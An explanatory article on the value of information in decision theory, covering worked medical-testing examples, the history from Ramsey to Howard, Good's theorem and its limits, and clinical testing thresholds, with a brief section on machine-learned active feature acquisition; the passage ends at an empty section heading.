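# Value of information and machine-learned acquisition of costly features

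## What an observation is worth before a decision

In decision theory, the value of information measures how much making an observation before a decision improves that decision on average. For example, a doctor can order a blood test before prescribing, and an oil company can pay for a seismic survey before drilling. Both could instead act immediately on their present beliefs. Spending something to learn more makes sense only if the result might change what they do.

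Philosophers, statisticians and engineers worked out the theory between the 1920s and the 1960s. Machine learning has since produced a very similar problem, active feature acquisition, in which a trained program decides case by case which further measurements are worth acquiring before it makes a prediction. Saying exactly how the two problems are alike requires a precise statement of the classical calculation.

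### The calculation

Call the unknown state of the world $\theta$: the patient is sick or healthy, the field holds oil or does not. The decision maker has a belief about $\theta$, which in this theory means nothing more than a set of probabilities $p(\theta)$, given whatever the decision maker has observed so far. There are some available actions $a$, and a payoff $u(a,\theta)$ for each pairing of action and state. Someone who has to act immediately can do no better than pick the action with the highest expected payoff, which yields

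$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

Now add an observation with possible results $z$. Each result would turn $p(\theta)$ into a revised belief $p(\theta \mid z)$, by Bayes' rule, and the decision maker would then choose the best action under the revised belief. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the expected payoff of looking first is an average over the results, each weighted by its probability:

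$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_z p(z)\,\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid z)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The value of information (VOI) is $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}}$. The net value of information is the VOI minus the cost $c$ of the observation. The observation is worth making if its net value is positive.

The two expressions differ only in where the maximum is taken. The observation lets the action depend on the result, whereas without it one action has to serve for every state. If the same action would be best whatever the result, the observation has no value for that decision.

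Two special cases have names of their own. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the true state exactly:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\max_a u(a,\theta) \;-\; V_{\text{now}}.$$

No observation can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of an imperfect observation, such as a blood test that sometimes errs or a survey of 200 customers. It has the usual formula, $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}}$, and is called "sample" information because statisticians had samples in mind. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) define both quantities and call the net value of an observation its "expected net gain of sampling".

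They also distinguish terminal analysis from preposterior analysis. Terminal analysis is the choice of an action once a result is known, so it can ignore results that might have occurred but did not. Preposterior analysis is the choice of whether to make the observation at all. The term refers to working out, before the observation, the beliefs that would hold after it. The analyst takes each possible result in turn, solves the terminal problem as if that result had occurred, and averages the answers.

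Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that $c$ can be subtracted at the end only if the payoff from the action and the cost of the observation can be measured in a common unit, and the decision maker's utility is linear in that unit over the range at stake. The unit does not have to be money. In their example, the director of a clinic who must decide whether to adopt a new drug can measure the benefit of the right choice in patients cured, and the cost of a further trial by its effect on cures among the patients who take part. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, the director can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make it worth adopting, and deduct that margin.

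### A worked example

Take a patient who has a certain disease with probability 20%. The doctor can treat or not, with these payoffs:

| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | −40 | −100 |
| Healthy | −10 | 0 |

Losses can be measured in any unit, such as days of good health, as long as the cost of any test is measured in the same unit. A healthy patient loses 10 units from treatment and gains nothing. For a sick patient, treatment prevents 60 of the 100 units they would otherwise lose to the disease.

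Without a test, treating has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−10) = −16. Not treating has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20. So the doctor should treat, even though four in five such patients are healthy.

A doctor who knew the state for certain would treat the sick and leave the healthy alone, for an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 0 = −8. The EVPI is the difference between −8 and −16, which is 8. All of it comes from the healthy patients, who each avoid a loss of 10, because the doctor would have treated the sick anyway.

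Real tests make two sorts of error, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Among 100 patients like this one, the expected counts are:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sick (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Healthy (80) | 16 | 64 |

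Preposterior analysis takes the columns one at a time. A positive result has probability 34%, and after it the chance of disease is 18/34, or about 53%. Treating then yields about −25.9 and not treating −52.9, so the doctor treats. A negative result has probability 66%, and after it the chance of disease is 2/66, or about 3%. Treating now yields about −10.9 and not treating −3.0, so the doctor does not treat. The average over the two results is

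$$0.34 \times (-25.88) + 0.66 \times (-3.03) = -10.8,$$

which is 5.2 better than −16. The test is worth 5.2. If it costs 2, its net value is 3.2 and the doctor should order it. If it costs 6, its net value is −0.8, and the doctor should skip it and treat straight away. That second price is well below the EVPI of 8, so a cost under the EVPI is necessary for a worthwhile test and nowhere near sufficient.

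The 5.2 comes entirely from negative results. After a positive result the doctor treats, as would have happened without the test, so nothing is gained. After a negative result, which happens 66% of the time, the doctor switches from treating to not treating, which is better by about 7.9. Counting patients gives the same total. Of the 100 patients, 64 healthy ones avoid an unnecessary treatment, a gain of 640, and two sick ones miss a treatment they would have received without the test, a loss of 120. The net gain is 520, or 5.2 per patient.

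So this worthwhile test leaves two patients in a hundred much worse off than no test would have. VOI is an average over results that are not yet known, so it can be positive even if some individual outcomes are very bad. The errors also account for the gap between 5.2 and the EVPI of 8. The 16 false positives lose 10 each and the two missed cases lose 60 each, a total of 280 over 100 patients, or 2.8 per patient.

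Another way to reach the same answer, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the normal form, is to list every complete rule for responding to the test and compare the rules directly. With two results and two actions, there are four rules. Always treating yields −16, never treating yields −20, treating only after a positive result yields −10.8, and treating only after a negative result yields −25.2. The best rule is the one the column-by-column method found, and Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the two methods always agree. They prefer the column-by-column method, partly because it lets a doctor who already has a positive result decide what to do without first working out what a negative one would have called for.

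### From Ramsey to Howard

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, a person should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing", as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey answered it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), which proves that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. Ramsey died in January 1930, and his note was published only in 1990, after the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in an archive in 1986.

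The argument takes only a few lines. Let $\phi(p)$ be the payoff that a person expects after giving some proposition the probability $p$ and acting as well as possible on it. Ramsey shows that the graph of $\phi$ curves upwards. Finding out a further fact would move the probability from $p$ to either $r$ or $s$, and the chances of the two moves are such that the average is still $p$. On an upward curve, the average of the heights at $r$ and $s$ lies above the height at $p$, and the difference is the gain from finding out. In the disease example the height at 20% is −16. The test moves the probability to 53% or to 3%, and the average height at those two points is −10.8. (The graph there consists of two straight lines with a bend where they meet, so a test too weak to carry the belief past the bend would gain nothing.)

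Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who had recently spent a year at Cambridge. She compared two people facing the same series of bets, one with more information about the events, and showed that the better-informed person's expected gains are at least as large as the other's.

Neither Ramsey nor Hosiasson accounted for the cost of observations. That cost entered the subject through statistics, largely in the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who had fled Vienna for the United States in 1938. Wald worked on two problems that later writers combined. According to *Abraham Wald* (Freeman, 2008), in 1939 he became the first to formally treat estimation and hypothesis testing as decisions under uncertainty, and in 1943 the first to give a general mathematical solution for testing hypotheses with data that arrive one item at a time.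 The American government kept the 1943 report secret until after the war.

The wartime work led to a stopping rule. In the version Wald presented in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), an investigator decides beforehand what risk of each wrong choice is tolerable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. This suits factory inspection, but it leaves open how to set the tolerable risks. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick addressed this in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) by assigning explicit costs to inappropriate action and to further sampling, which together determine the best time to stop.

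Robert Schlaifer, of Harvard Business School, brought this way of thinking to managers in a 1959 textbook, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*. He seems to have developed it on his own. The statistician Leonard Savage had published the standard foundation for such reasoning, *The Foundations of Statistics*, in 1954. In a preface to the later edition, Savage (1972) wrote that Schlaifer's ideas had developed entirely independently of that book and called them "more down to earth and less spellbound by tradition".

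Two years after the textbook, Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa published the mathematical treatment that most of the vocabulary above comes from. They acknowledged a great debt to Wald, Blackwell and Girshick, among others. They also offered "better than even money" that any particular formula of theirs was already in print somewhere, and Hosiasson's paper suggests they were right.

Their book also gives a practical way to avoid needless computation when choosing a sample size. No sample is worth more than the EVPI, so the analyst can ignore any sample size that would cost more than that. Once the analyst has evaluated a modest sample, the limit becomes tighter, because any spending beyond that sample is justified only up to the average loss that would remain after it. In the disease example, the test's errors leave an average loss of 2.8. A doctor planning to follow the first test with a second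 therefore knows that the second cannot add more than 2.8 on average, however accurate it is.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave the subject its most memorable illustration in "Information Value Theory", a paper of 1966 that Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint. A firm is bidding for a contract. It does not know what the work will cost it, and takes every figure between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. It does not know the lowest bid among its competitors either, and takes every figure between 0 and 2 to be equally likely. The two unknowns are independent. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $1 - b/2$ and, if it wins, earns $b - 1/2$ on average, so the expected profit is

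$$\left(1 - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. (Ninety-sixths are an odd unit, but they make the comparisons easy.)

A clairvoyant then offers to reveal one of the unknowns for a fee. If the firm learned its own cost $p$, it would bid $1 + p/2$, and its expected profit would rise from 27/96 to 28/96. If it instead learned the lowest competing bid, it would bid just under it whenever that bid exceeded the firm's expected cost of 1/2, and would otherwise stay out. Its expected profit would then be 54/96. Knowing the lowest competing bid is therefore worth 27/96, compared with 1/96 for knowing the firm's own cost.

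A factor of 27 is startling, given that the range of the competing bid is only twice as wide as that of the cost. Howard explains that the firm can do more with knowledge of the competing bid than with knowledge of its own cost. Knowing the competing bid lets the firm decide whether it wins and at what price, while knowing its own cost protects it from taking on unprofitable work but doesn't help it find out whether it will get the contract. Howard rejected measures of information that use probabilities alone, such as Claude Shannon's, because the value of a fact depends on what the decision maker can do with it.

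The clairvoyant is also a practical benchmark. No cost study can do better than reveal the cost exactly, so the firm should not hire accountants to investigate its own costs unless they charge well under 1/96. Learning both facts together from the clairvoyant is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

### Active feature acquisition

The examples so far began with stated probabilities and payoffs, but active feature acquisition starts from records of past cases. Imagine a hospital program that predicts whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, beginning with the patient's age and blood pressure. An electrocardiogram, a blood test and a scan are available, each at its own price. If the electrocardiogram leaves little doubt, the program stops and gives its prediction. Otherwise it goes on to the blood test, and perhaps to the scan. Machine-learning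 researchers call each measurement a feature, though in *AFABench* (2025), a framework for comparing methods, a single purchase may also reveal a group of features, such as a patch of an image. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes the aim as a trade-off, made separately for each case, between the quality of the prediction and the cost of the features, and places the problem within the wider literature on optimal information acquisition.

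Much of this matches the doctor's problem, with features as the tests and a trained model's output probabilities as the doctor's belief. But the program's payoff is usually the quality of its prediction, whereas the doctor's was the patient's health. The program also acquires features in sequence, so the value of an electrocardiogram may depend on what it could acquire next. And since nobody supplies a sensitivity or a specificity, it has to learn from data what each feature is likely to show. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) names two common ways to build such a program. One is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and the other is to acquire, at each step, the feature that carries the most information about the answer. Neither appears to be the subtraction $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}}$. They could still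 be the same calculation, with estimates in place of the doctor's known numbers, or a different one that happens to order similar tests.

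## What holds for the value of information in general

Philosophers now use the name "Good's theorem" for Ramsey's result that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. The British statistician I. J. Good proved it again in a three-page note in 1967, when Ramsey's proof was still unpublished. Torsell recounts that Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised a version of Keynes's question ten years earlier.

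### Good's theorem

The proof needs the following premises, most of which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, spell out:

- The observation is free in every sense: no fee, no delay and no lost options.
- Making the observation does not change anything on which the payoffs depend.
- The decision maker will learn exactly one of a set of results that exclude each other and cover every case.
- The decision maker will revise beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows this beforehand.
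- Both before and after looking, the decision maker has a single probability for each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Write $p(\theta,z)$ for the probability that the state is $\theta$ and the result is $z$. The payoffs of looking and of acting immediately are then

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_z \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta,z)\,u(a,\theta), \qquad V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_z \sum_\theta p(\theta,z)\,u(a,\theta).$$

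Let $a^*$ be the best action without looking. After any result $z$, the best action does at least as well as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is one of the options. Averaging over the results gives $V_{\text{look}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$. The two are equal only if $a^*$ remains a best action after every possible result.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income. Choosing the best tax regime for each region cannot produce a lower total than imposing one regime everywhere.

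The average in the theorem uses the decision maker's own probabilities. If those are wrong, looking can do harm even on average.

### When a premise fails

In a game, getting information can change how other people act. For example, a used car might be equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth \$8,000 to its owner and \$10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to the owner and \$2,000 to the buyer. While neither knows which it is, the car is worth \$4,000 on average to the owner and \$6,000 to the buyer, so they can trade at \$5,000.

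Now suppose a mechanic inspects the car for free while the buyer watches, and tells only the owner the result, which the owner cannot prove. An owner who knows that the car is good will not sell for less than \$8,000, and the buyer will not pay that much for a car that may be bad. The buyer therefore concludes that any car still on offer is bad, and the price falls to, say, \$1,000. The owner ends up with a car worth \$8,000 half the time and \$1,000 the other half, an average of \$4,500, which is \$500 less than without the inspection. If the inspection had been secret, the buyer would still have paid \$5,000 and the owner would have averaged \$6,500. Good's theorem covers the secret inspection but not the public one, because the owner's payoff depends on the buyer's offer, which the public inspection changes.

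Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example, in which glances at different positions can leave some of the same possibilities open. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a person who glances at it learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" seems twice as likely as "odd", although the truth is odd. If the hand is at an even position, "odd" seems twice as likely. Suppose a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays \$1. A person should decline both bets before looking, but after looking will always buy the losing one, because it then seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning.

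Ahmed and Salow argue that inexact perception does not tell people exactly what it has ruled out. If it did, someone who had narrowed the hand down to 52, 53 and 54 could work out that it is at 53, the only position that would leave those three, and the example would fail. The example also needs beliefs spread almost evenly, with more than 25% on each of the two neighbouring positions. Someone who gave the true position 80% would bet correctly. So the case is narrow, and it does not arise for a laboratory report that reads either "positive" or "negative".

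The premise about expected utility is more widely disputed. Consider a draw of a number from 1 to 100, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, if high numbers pay nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play safe, if high numbers pay nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble, if high numbers pay a million | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Play safe, if high numbers pay a million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

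In the Allais paradox, people choose between two bets on a random number. If the number is 11 or lower, the safer bet pays a million and the riskier one gives ten chances in eleven of five million. If it is higher, both bets pay the same amount. Most people take the riskier bet when that amount is nothing and the safer one when it is a million. No expected-utility maximiser could have both preferences, because high numbers pay the same under either bet. Suppose people can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is not, they face the same choice in both problems. Someone who would then take the riskier bet has a reason not to find out when high numbers pay a million, because they would take the bet they now reject if they learned that the number was low. Someone who would take the safer bet has the same reason when high numbers pay nothing. Ahmed and Salow claim only that these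 preferences are not obviously irrational.

Imprecise probabilities can also make a person willing to pay to avoid information. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed out of sight, and a bet on heads costs 50 cents and pays \$1.10, for an average profit of 5 cents. Suppose also that a person knows only that the chance it rained in some distant city is between 10% and 90%. A friend offers to reveal whether "the coin landed heads" and "it rained there" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the chance that it rained, which is between 10% and 90%. If they differ, it becomes the chance that it did not rain, which has the same range. A person who judges each bet by its worst case will refuse the bet after either report, and so would pay up to 5 cents not to hear it.

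In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. Some of those theories require people to avoid free evidence in certain cases, while others only permit them to avoid it. Bradley and Steele favour the permissive theories.

Ahmed and Salow retain the weaker principle that one should make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so is free. A doctor who can choose among all the rules for responding to a test, including "always treat" and "never treat", cannot do worse than one who can choose only between those two. This principle still holds in the clock and lottery cases because nobody has to learn the answer, and a programmed machine could carry out the rule.

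### When one test beats another for everyone

Good's theorem compares a test with no test. Two doctors with different patients and treatments may still disagree about which of two tests is better. In 1951 David Blackwell found the condition under which everyone agrees. One test is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs, exactly when the worse test is a garbled copy of the better one. That means that someone could reproduce the worse test by taking each result of the better one and altering it at random, without knowing the true state. In symbols, if $q(z \mid \theta)$ describes the better test and $q'(z' \mid \theta)$ the worse, there are probabilities $g(z' \mid z)$ such that

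$$q'(z' \mid \theta) = \sum_z g(z' \mid z)\,q(z \mid \theta).$$

The better test cannot leave anyone worse off, because they can randomly garble its results to imitate the other test. The harder half of the theorem is that if no such garbling exists, some decision maker prefers the other test.

The test in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and was worth 5.2. If a clerk reverses one result in ten at random, the sensitivity falls to 82%, the specificity to 74% and the value to about 3.8. Such random reversals cannot make the test more valuable to any doctor, whatever decision it informs.

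When a disease is either present or absent and each test has two results, one test is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when, starting from the same prior, it leaves the probability of disease at least as high after a positive result and at least as low after a negative one. The original test moves a 20% patient to 53% or 3%, so it meets this condition against a test that moves the patient to 25% or 13%, but not against one that moves the patient to 60% or 15%. A doctor whose treatment was so dangerous that it made sense only above 55% would gain something from that last test and nothing from the original. In most pairs of tests, each is better for some decisions, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them.

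### Bits and worth

Entropy does rank every pair of tests. It measures uncertainty in bits, and for a disease with probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A test's average reduction in entropy is a natural measure of how much the doctor learns from the test, but can be a poor guide to the test's value.

The doctor in the example should treat if the probability of disease is above the treatment threshold, the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives this threshold as $C/(C+B)$, where $C$ is the loss from treating a healthy patient and $B$ is the gain from treating a sick one. Here the threshold is $10/(10+60) = 1/7$, or about 14.3%.

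Call the test that leads to 60% or 15% test A, and the one that leads to 25% or 13% test B:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher probability of disease | 60%, with chance 1/9 | 25%, with chance 7/12 |
| Lower probability of disease | 15%, with chance 8/9 | 13%, with chance 5/12 |
| Average fall in entropy | 0.072 bits | 0.016 bits |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.375 |

Test A provides more than four times as much information as Test B but is worthless, because the doctor treats at both 15% and 60%. Test B barely changes the probability, but 5 times in 12 it lowers it to 13%, where the doctor stops treating and gains 0.9 units. Howard gave another example in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson reprint. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns the same amount of information to each.

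Entropy does measure the value of information exactly for one kind of decision. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability and suffers log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what turns out to be true. The forecaster does best by announcing their honest belief, and the average penalty is then the entropy of that belief. To this forecaster, test A is worth 0.072 and test B is worth 0.016. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it gives the value of information in some decision problem. Entropy is valid by this standard, but the straight-line distance between the old belief and the new one is not, because no decision problem gives information that value. Howard's objection therefore applies to using entropy for other kinds of decision, which matters for machine-learning methods that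 train on entropy.

### Risk attitude

The doctor's payoffs were measured in units for which only the average mattered. Money is often different, since many people would refuse an even chance of winning or losing \$1,000. Decision analysts describe such a person with a utility function $U$ that rises more slowly as the amount of money grows, and assume the person maximises average utility.

That gives two ways to say what information is worth. The expected utility gain is the increase in average $U$ from looking free of charge. The buying price is the highest fee the person would pay, the $b$ that solves

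$$\sum_z p(z)\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid z)\,U\big(x(a,\theta)-b\big) = \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U\big(x(a,\theta)\big),$$

where $x(a,\theta)$ is the payoff in money. Because the fee is inside $U$, simple subtraction will not generally find it.

Subtraction does work under what Howard called the delta property, which is that adding any sum to every outcome of a gamble adds the same sum to its certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Heckerman and colleagues assume the delta property so that they can subtract a test's cost from its value. It holds if $U$ is linear, which was Raiffa and Schlaifer's condition, and also if $U$ is exponential, as in $U(x) = 1 - e^{-x/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the person's risk tolerance and is larger for people who mind risk less. In both cases the buying price is the increase in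 the certainty equivalent.

Even with exponential utility, the gain in expected utility and the buying price can rank information differently across decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of a firm with two departments. Department 1 can accept or decline an even chance of winning or losing \$1,000. Department 2 can take a sure \$1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning \$2,000 and a 10% chance of losing \$2,000. With a risk tolerance of \$3,000, learning the gamble's outcome in advance raises expected utility by 0.142 in Department 1 and by 0.123 in Department 2, but the buying prices are about \$459 and \$623. Department 2 has better prospects, so it is on a flatter part of the utility curve, where the same gain in dollars adds less utility. A firm comparing its departments should ask them for buying prices. The two measures are certain to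 agree across different decisions only if utility is linear.

Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found no general rule that more cautious people pay more for information. He found that features of the information system can have a consistent effect on its value, but features of the decision maker do not. Abbas and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, show that when people choose whether to accept or reject an investment, the effect of risk aversion depends on what they would do without the information.

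Suppose an investment wins or loses \$1,000. If the chance of winning is 40%, a risk-neutral investor would stay out, and would pay \$400 to learn the outcome in advance. A more cautious investor with a risk tolerance of \$3,000 would pay only about \$361. If the chance of winning is 80%, both would invest without the information, and the cautious investor would pay more for it, about \$292 against \$200. The order reverses because the information removes a possible loss for people who would have invested anyway, while it offers those who would have stayed out only a chance of a gain, which cautious people value less. Abbas and colleagues also find that, among people who would invest anyway, the more cautious do not necessarily pay more if the information only narrows down the outcome.

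### Why a little information can be worth nothing

A buyer can often choose how much information to get, such as how many hours of market research to pay for. The first unit of most goods is worth the most, but Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value.

For example, suppose the state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person must guess a number and loses the square of the error. A signal about the state is right with probability $(1+t)/2$, so $t=0$ is useless and $t=1$ is perfect. Without the signal, the best guess is 0, which loses 1. With it, the best guess is $t$ or $-t$, depending on the signal, and the average loss is $1-t^2$. The signal is therefore worth $t^2$, so a signal with $t=0.1$ is worth a hundredth as much as a perfect one. If information costs $c$ per unit of $t$, the net value is $t^2 - ct$,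 which is negative for any $t$ between 0 and $c$. The buyer should therefore get either a perfect signal, if $c$ is below 1, or no signal, if $c$ is above 1.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain why this happens and extend the result beyond the finite cases that Radner and Stiglitz considered. A very weak signal changes the action only slightly, and this raises the payoff very little because the payoff is almost flat near the best action. The argument requires the best action to change smoothly as information is added, starting from one action that does not depend on the signal. It also requires the signal's probabilities to change smoothly with the amount of information. A unique best action helps satisfy the first condition, provided that a small amount of information changes beliefs only a little.

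The disease example shows what happens when these conditions hold and when they fail. If the probability of disease is 20%, a weak enough test cannot bring it below the treatment threshold of 1/7, so the test is worth exactly zero. One run of test A is worth nothing for this reason, but two independent runs can bring the probability down to 11% and are together worth 1.8. For a patient exactly at 1/7, treating and not treating are tied, and even a very weak test has value in proportion to its strength. The result also does not apply to a scanner that reveals the truth with probability $t$ and otherwise shows nothing. The scanner is worth $8t$, a fraction $t$ of the EVPI of 8, because even when $t$ is small it sometimes shows for certain whether the patient has the disease.

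Measuring information by the number of observations can also restore diminishing returns. Suppose the unknown is a quantity with a normal distribution of variance 1, each measurement has independent normal noise of variance 1, and the loss is again the squared error. Then $n$ measurements are worth $n/(n+1)$, so the first is worth 1/2 and the second adds 1/6. But Chade and Schlee construct another case in which each further observation adds more than the last. They also prove that if the first small amount of information has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, relabelling the scale on which information is measured cannot make the buyer's problem well behaved.

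Later work has looked for conditions that do not depend on the decision. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives one that concerns only how the signal changes near zero information. If it holds, a little information has no marginal value for anyone. If it fails, a little information has marginal value for at least one decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information always gives diminishing returns, while another, adversarial way almost never does. The practical danger for someone planning a study is stopping too soon, because a small trial can cost more than it is worth even when a larger one would pay for itself.

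## Screening and testing: whom to test, and which studies to fund

The doctor's patient had a 20% chance of disease. A clinic sees patients at every level of risk, and a little algebra gives one rule for all of them. Let $p$ be the probability of disease. As before, $B$ is the gain from treating a sick patient (60 units) and $C$ the loss from treating a healthy one (10 units). Compared with leaving the patient alone, treatment gains on average

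$$pB - (1-p)C.$$

This is zero at the treatment threshold, $p = C/(C+B)$, and positive for any higher $p$. Only the ratio of $C$ to $B$ matters, so the choice of units makes no difference.

### The two testing thresholds

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added a test to this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor can now leave the patient alone, treat straight away, or test and treat only after a positive result. Write $Se$ for the test's sensitivity, $Sp$ for its specificity and $c$ for its cost. Compared with leaving the patient alone, testing gains

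$$p\,Se\,B - (1-p)(1-Sp)\,C - c.$$

The first term is the benefit to sick patients whom the test finds, and the second is the harm to healthy patients who test positive. Testing is better than leaving the patient alone if the whole expression is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{(1-Sp)\,C + c}{(1-Sp)\,C + Se\,B}.$$

Testing is better than treating straight away if the expression exceeds $pB-(1-p)C$. After some rearrangement, that becomes $(1-p)\,Sp\,C - c > p\,(1-Se)\,B$. The healthy patients who escape treatment have to outweigh both the cost of the test and the sick patients whom it misses. Solving for $p$ gives

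$$p < \frac{Sp\,C - c}{Sp\,C + (1-Se)\,B}.$$

Pauker and Kassirer called the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. In the example, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a cost of 2, the lower limit is $(2+2)/(2+54)$, or 7.1%, and the upper limit is $(8-2)/(8+6)$, or 42.9%. The doctor should leave patients below 7.1% alone, treat those above 42.9% without testing them, and test everyone in between. Changing one number at a time moves the limits as follows:

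| | Test from | Test up to |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, test costs 2 | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Test is free | 3.6% | 57.1% |
| Test costs 5 | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Sensitivity is 100% | 6.5% | 75.0% |
| Specificity is 100% | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Treatment does twice the harm ($C=20$) | 10.3% | 63.6% |

Sensitivity matters most at the upper limit, where the doctor would treat without a test and the main danger of testing is a false negative. Near the lower limit, the doctor would otherwise do nothing, so the main danger is a false positive and specificity matters more. A higher test cost narrows the range from both ends. At a cost of 6, the two limits meet at the treatment threshold of 1/7, and above that cost the doctor should not test anybody. The test is worth most for a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, for whom the doctor has no reason to prefer either action.

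If the test is free, a positive result would bring a patient at the lower limit up to the treatment threshold, and a negative result would bring a patient at the upper limit down to it. Outside that range, neither result can change the treatment. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) use this cost-free version in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, but warn that an expensive or harmful test can be the wrong choice even for a patient inside the range.

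The formulas also assume that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests return a number, such as a concentration in the blood, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a positive result. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test, so fixing a single cutoff makes the testing range too narrow. Suppose a stricter cutoff for the example's test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and a looser one had 97% and 60%. Using the strict cutoff for low-risk patients and the loose one for high-risk patients would widen the range from 7.1–42.9% to 5.9–51.3%.

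A further assumption is that $B$ and $C$ stay the same as $p$ changes. *The threshold model revisited* considers the case where they vary with $p$, which seems likely if patients with a higher probability of disease also tend to have more severe disease.

### Where doctors put the threshold

Researchers can calculate a treatment threshold from data on harms and benefits, or ask doctors what theirs is. For tuberculosis, the two methods give very different answers. In one of five studies found by De Rooij and colleagues, 28 health professionals in Rwanda said on average that they would start treatment at a probability of tuberculosis of about 52.5%. Their own estimates of the harms and benefits implied a threshold of 2.8%, and figures from the medical literature implied 2.7%. In another, 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave a threshold of 25%, while their own estimates implied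 2.9%.

The Rwandan group roughly agreed with the literature about the inputs, and the difference arose when they combined them. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death they cause by treating than about one they allow by not treating. Including regret and financial cost in the Rwandan calculation raises the threshold to 11.9%, which explains only part of the gap.

A South African study inferred clinicians' treatment thresholds from their choices instead of asking them for a number. The researchers showed clinicians imaginary patients with HIV, each with a stated probability of tuberculosis, and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. For hospital patients who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, these choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if stable. With a rapid molecular test available, the testing range would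 be 0.08% to 23% for unstable patients and 8.2% to 97% for stable ones.

Taken literally, a threshold of 79.6% means that the harm of treating a healthy person is about four times the benefit of treating a sick one. That is hard to believe for a disease that often kills. The clinicians probably understood "do not treat" as "do not treat yet", since a stable patient can come back for another test. The threshold model allows for only one test and one final decision.

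Even with agreed thresholds, doctors would still have to estimate each patient's risk correctly. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) found that physicians test some patients at predictably low risk of a heart attack and fail to test others at high risk.

### The sixth stool guaiac

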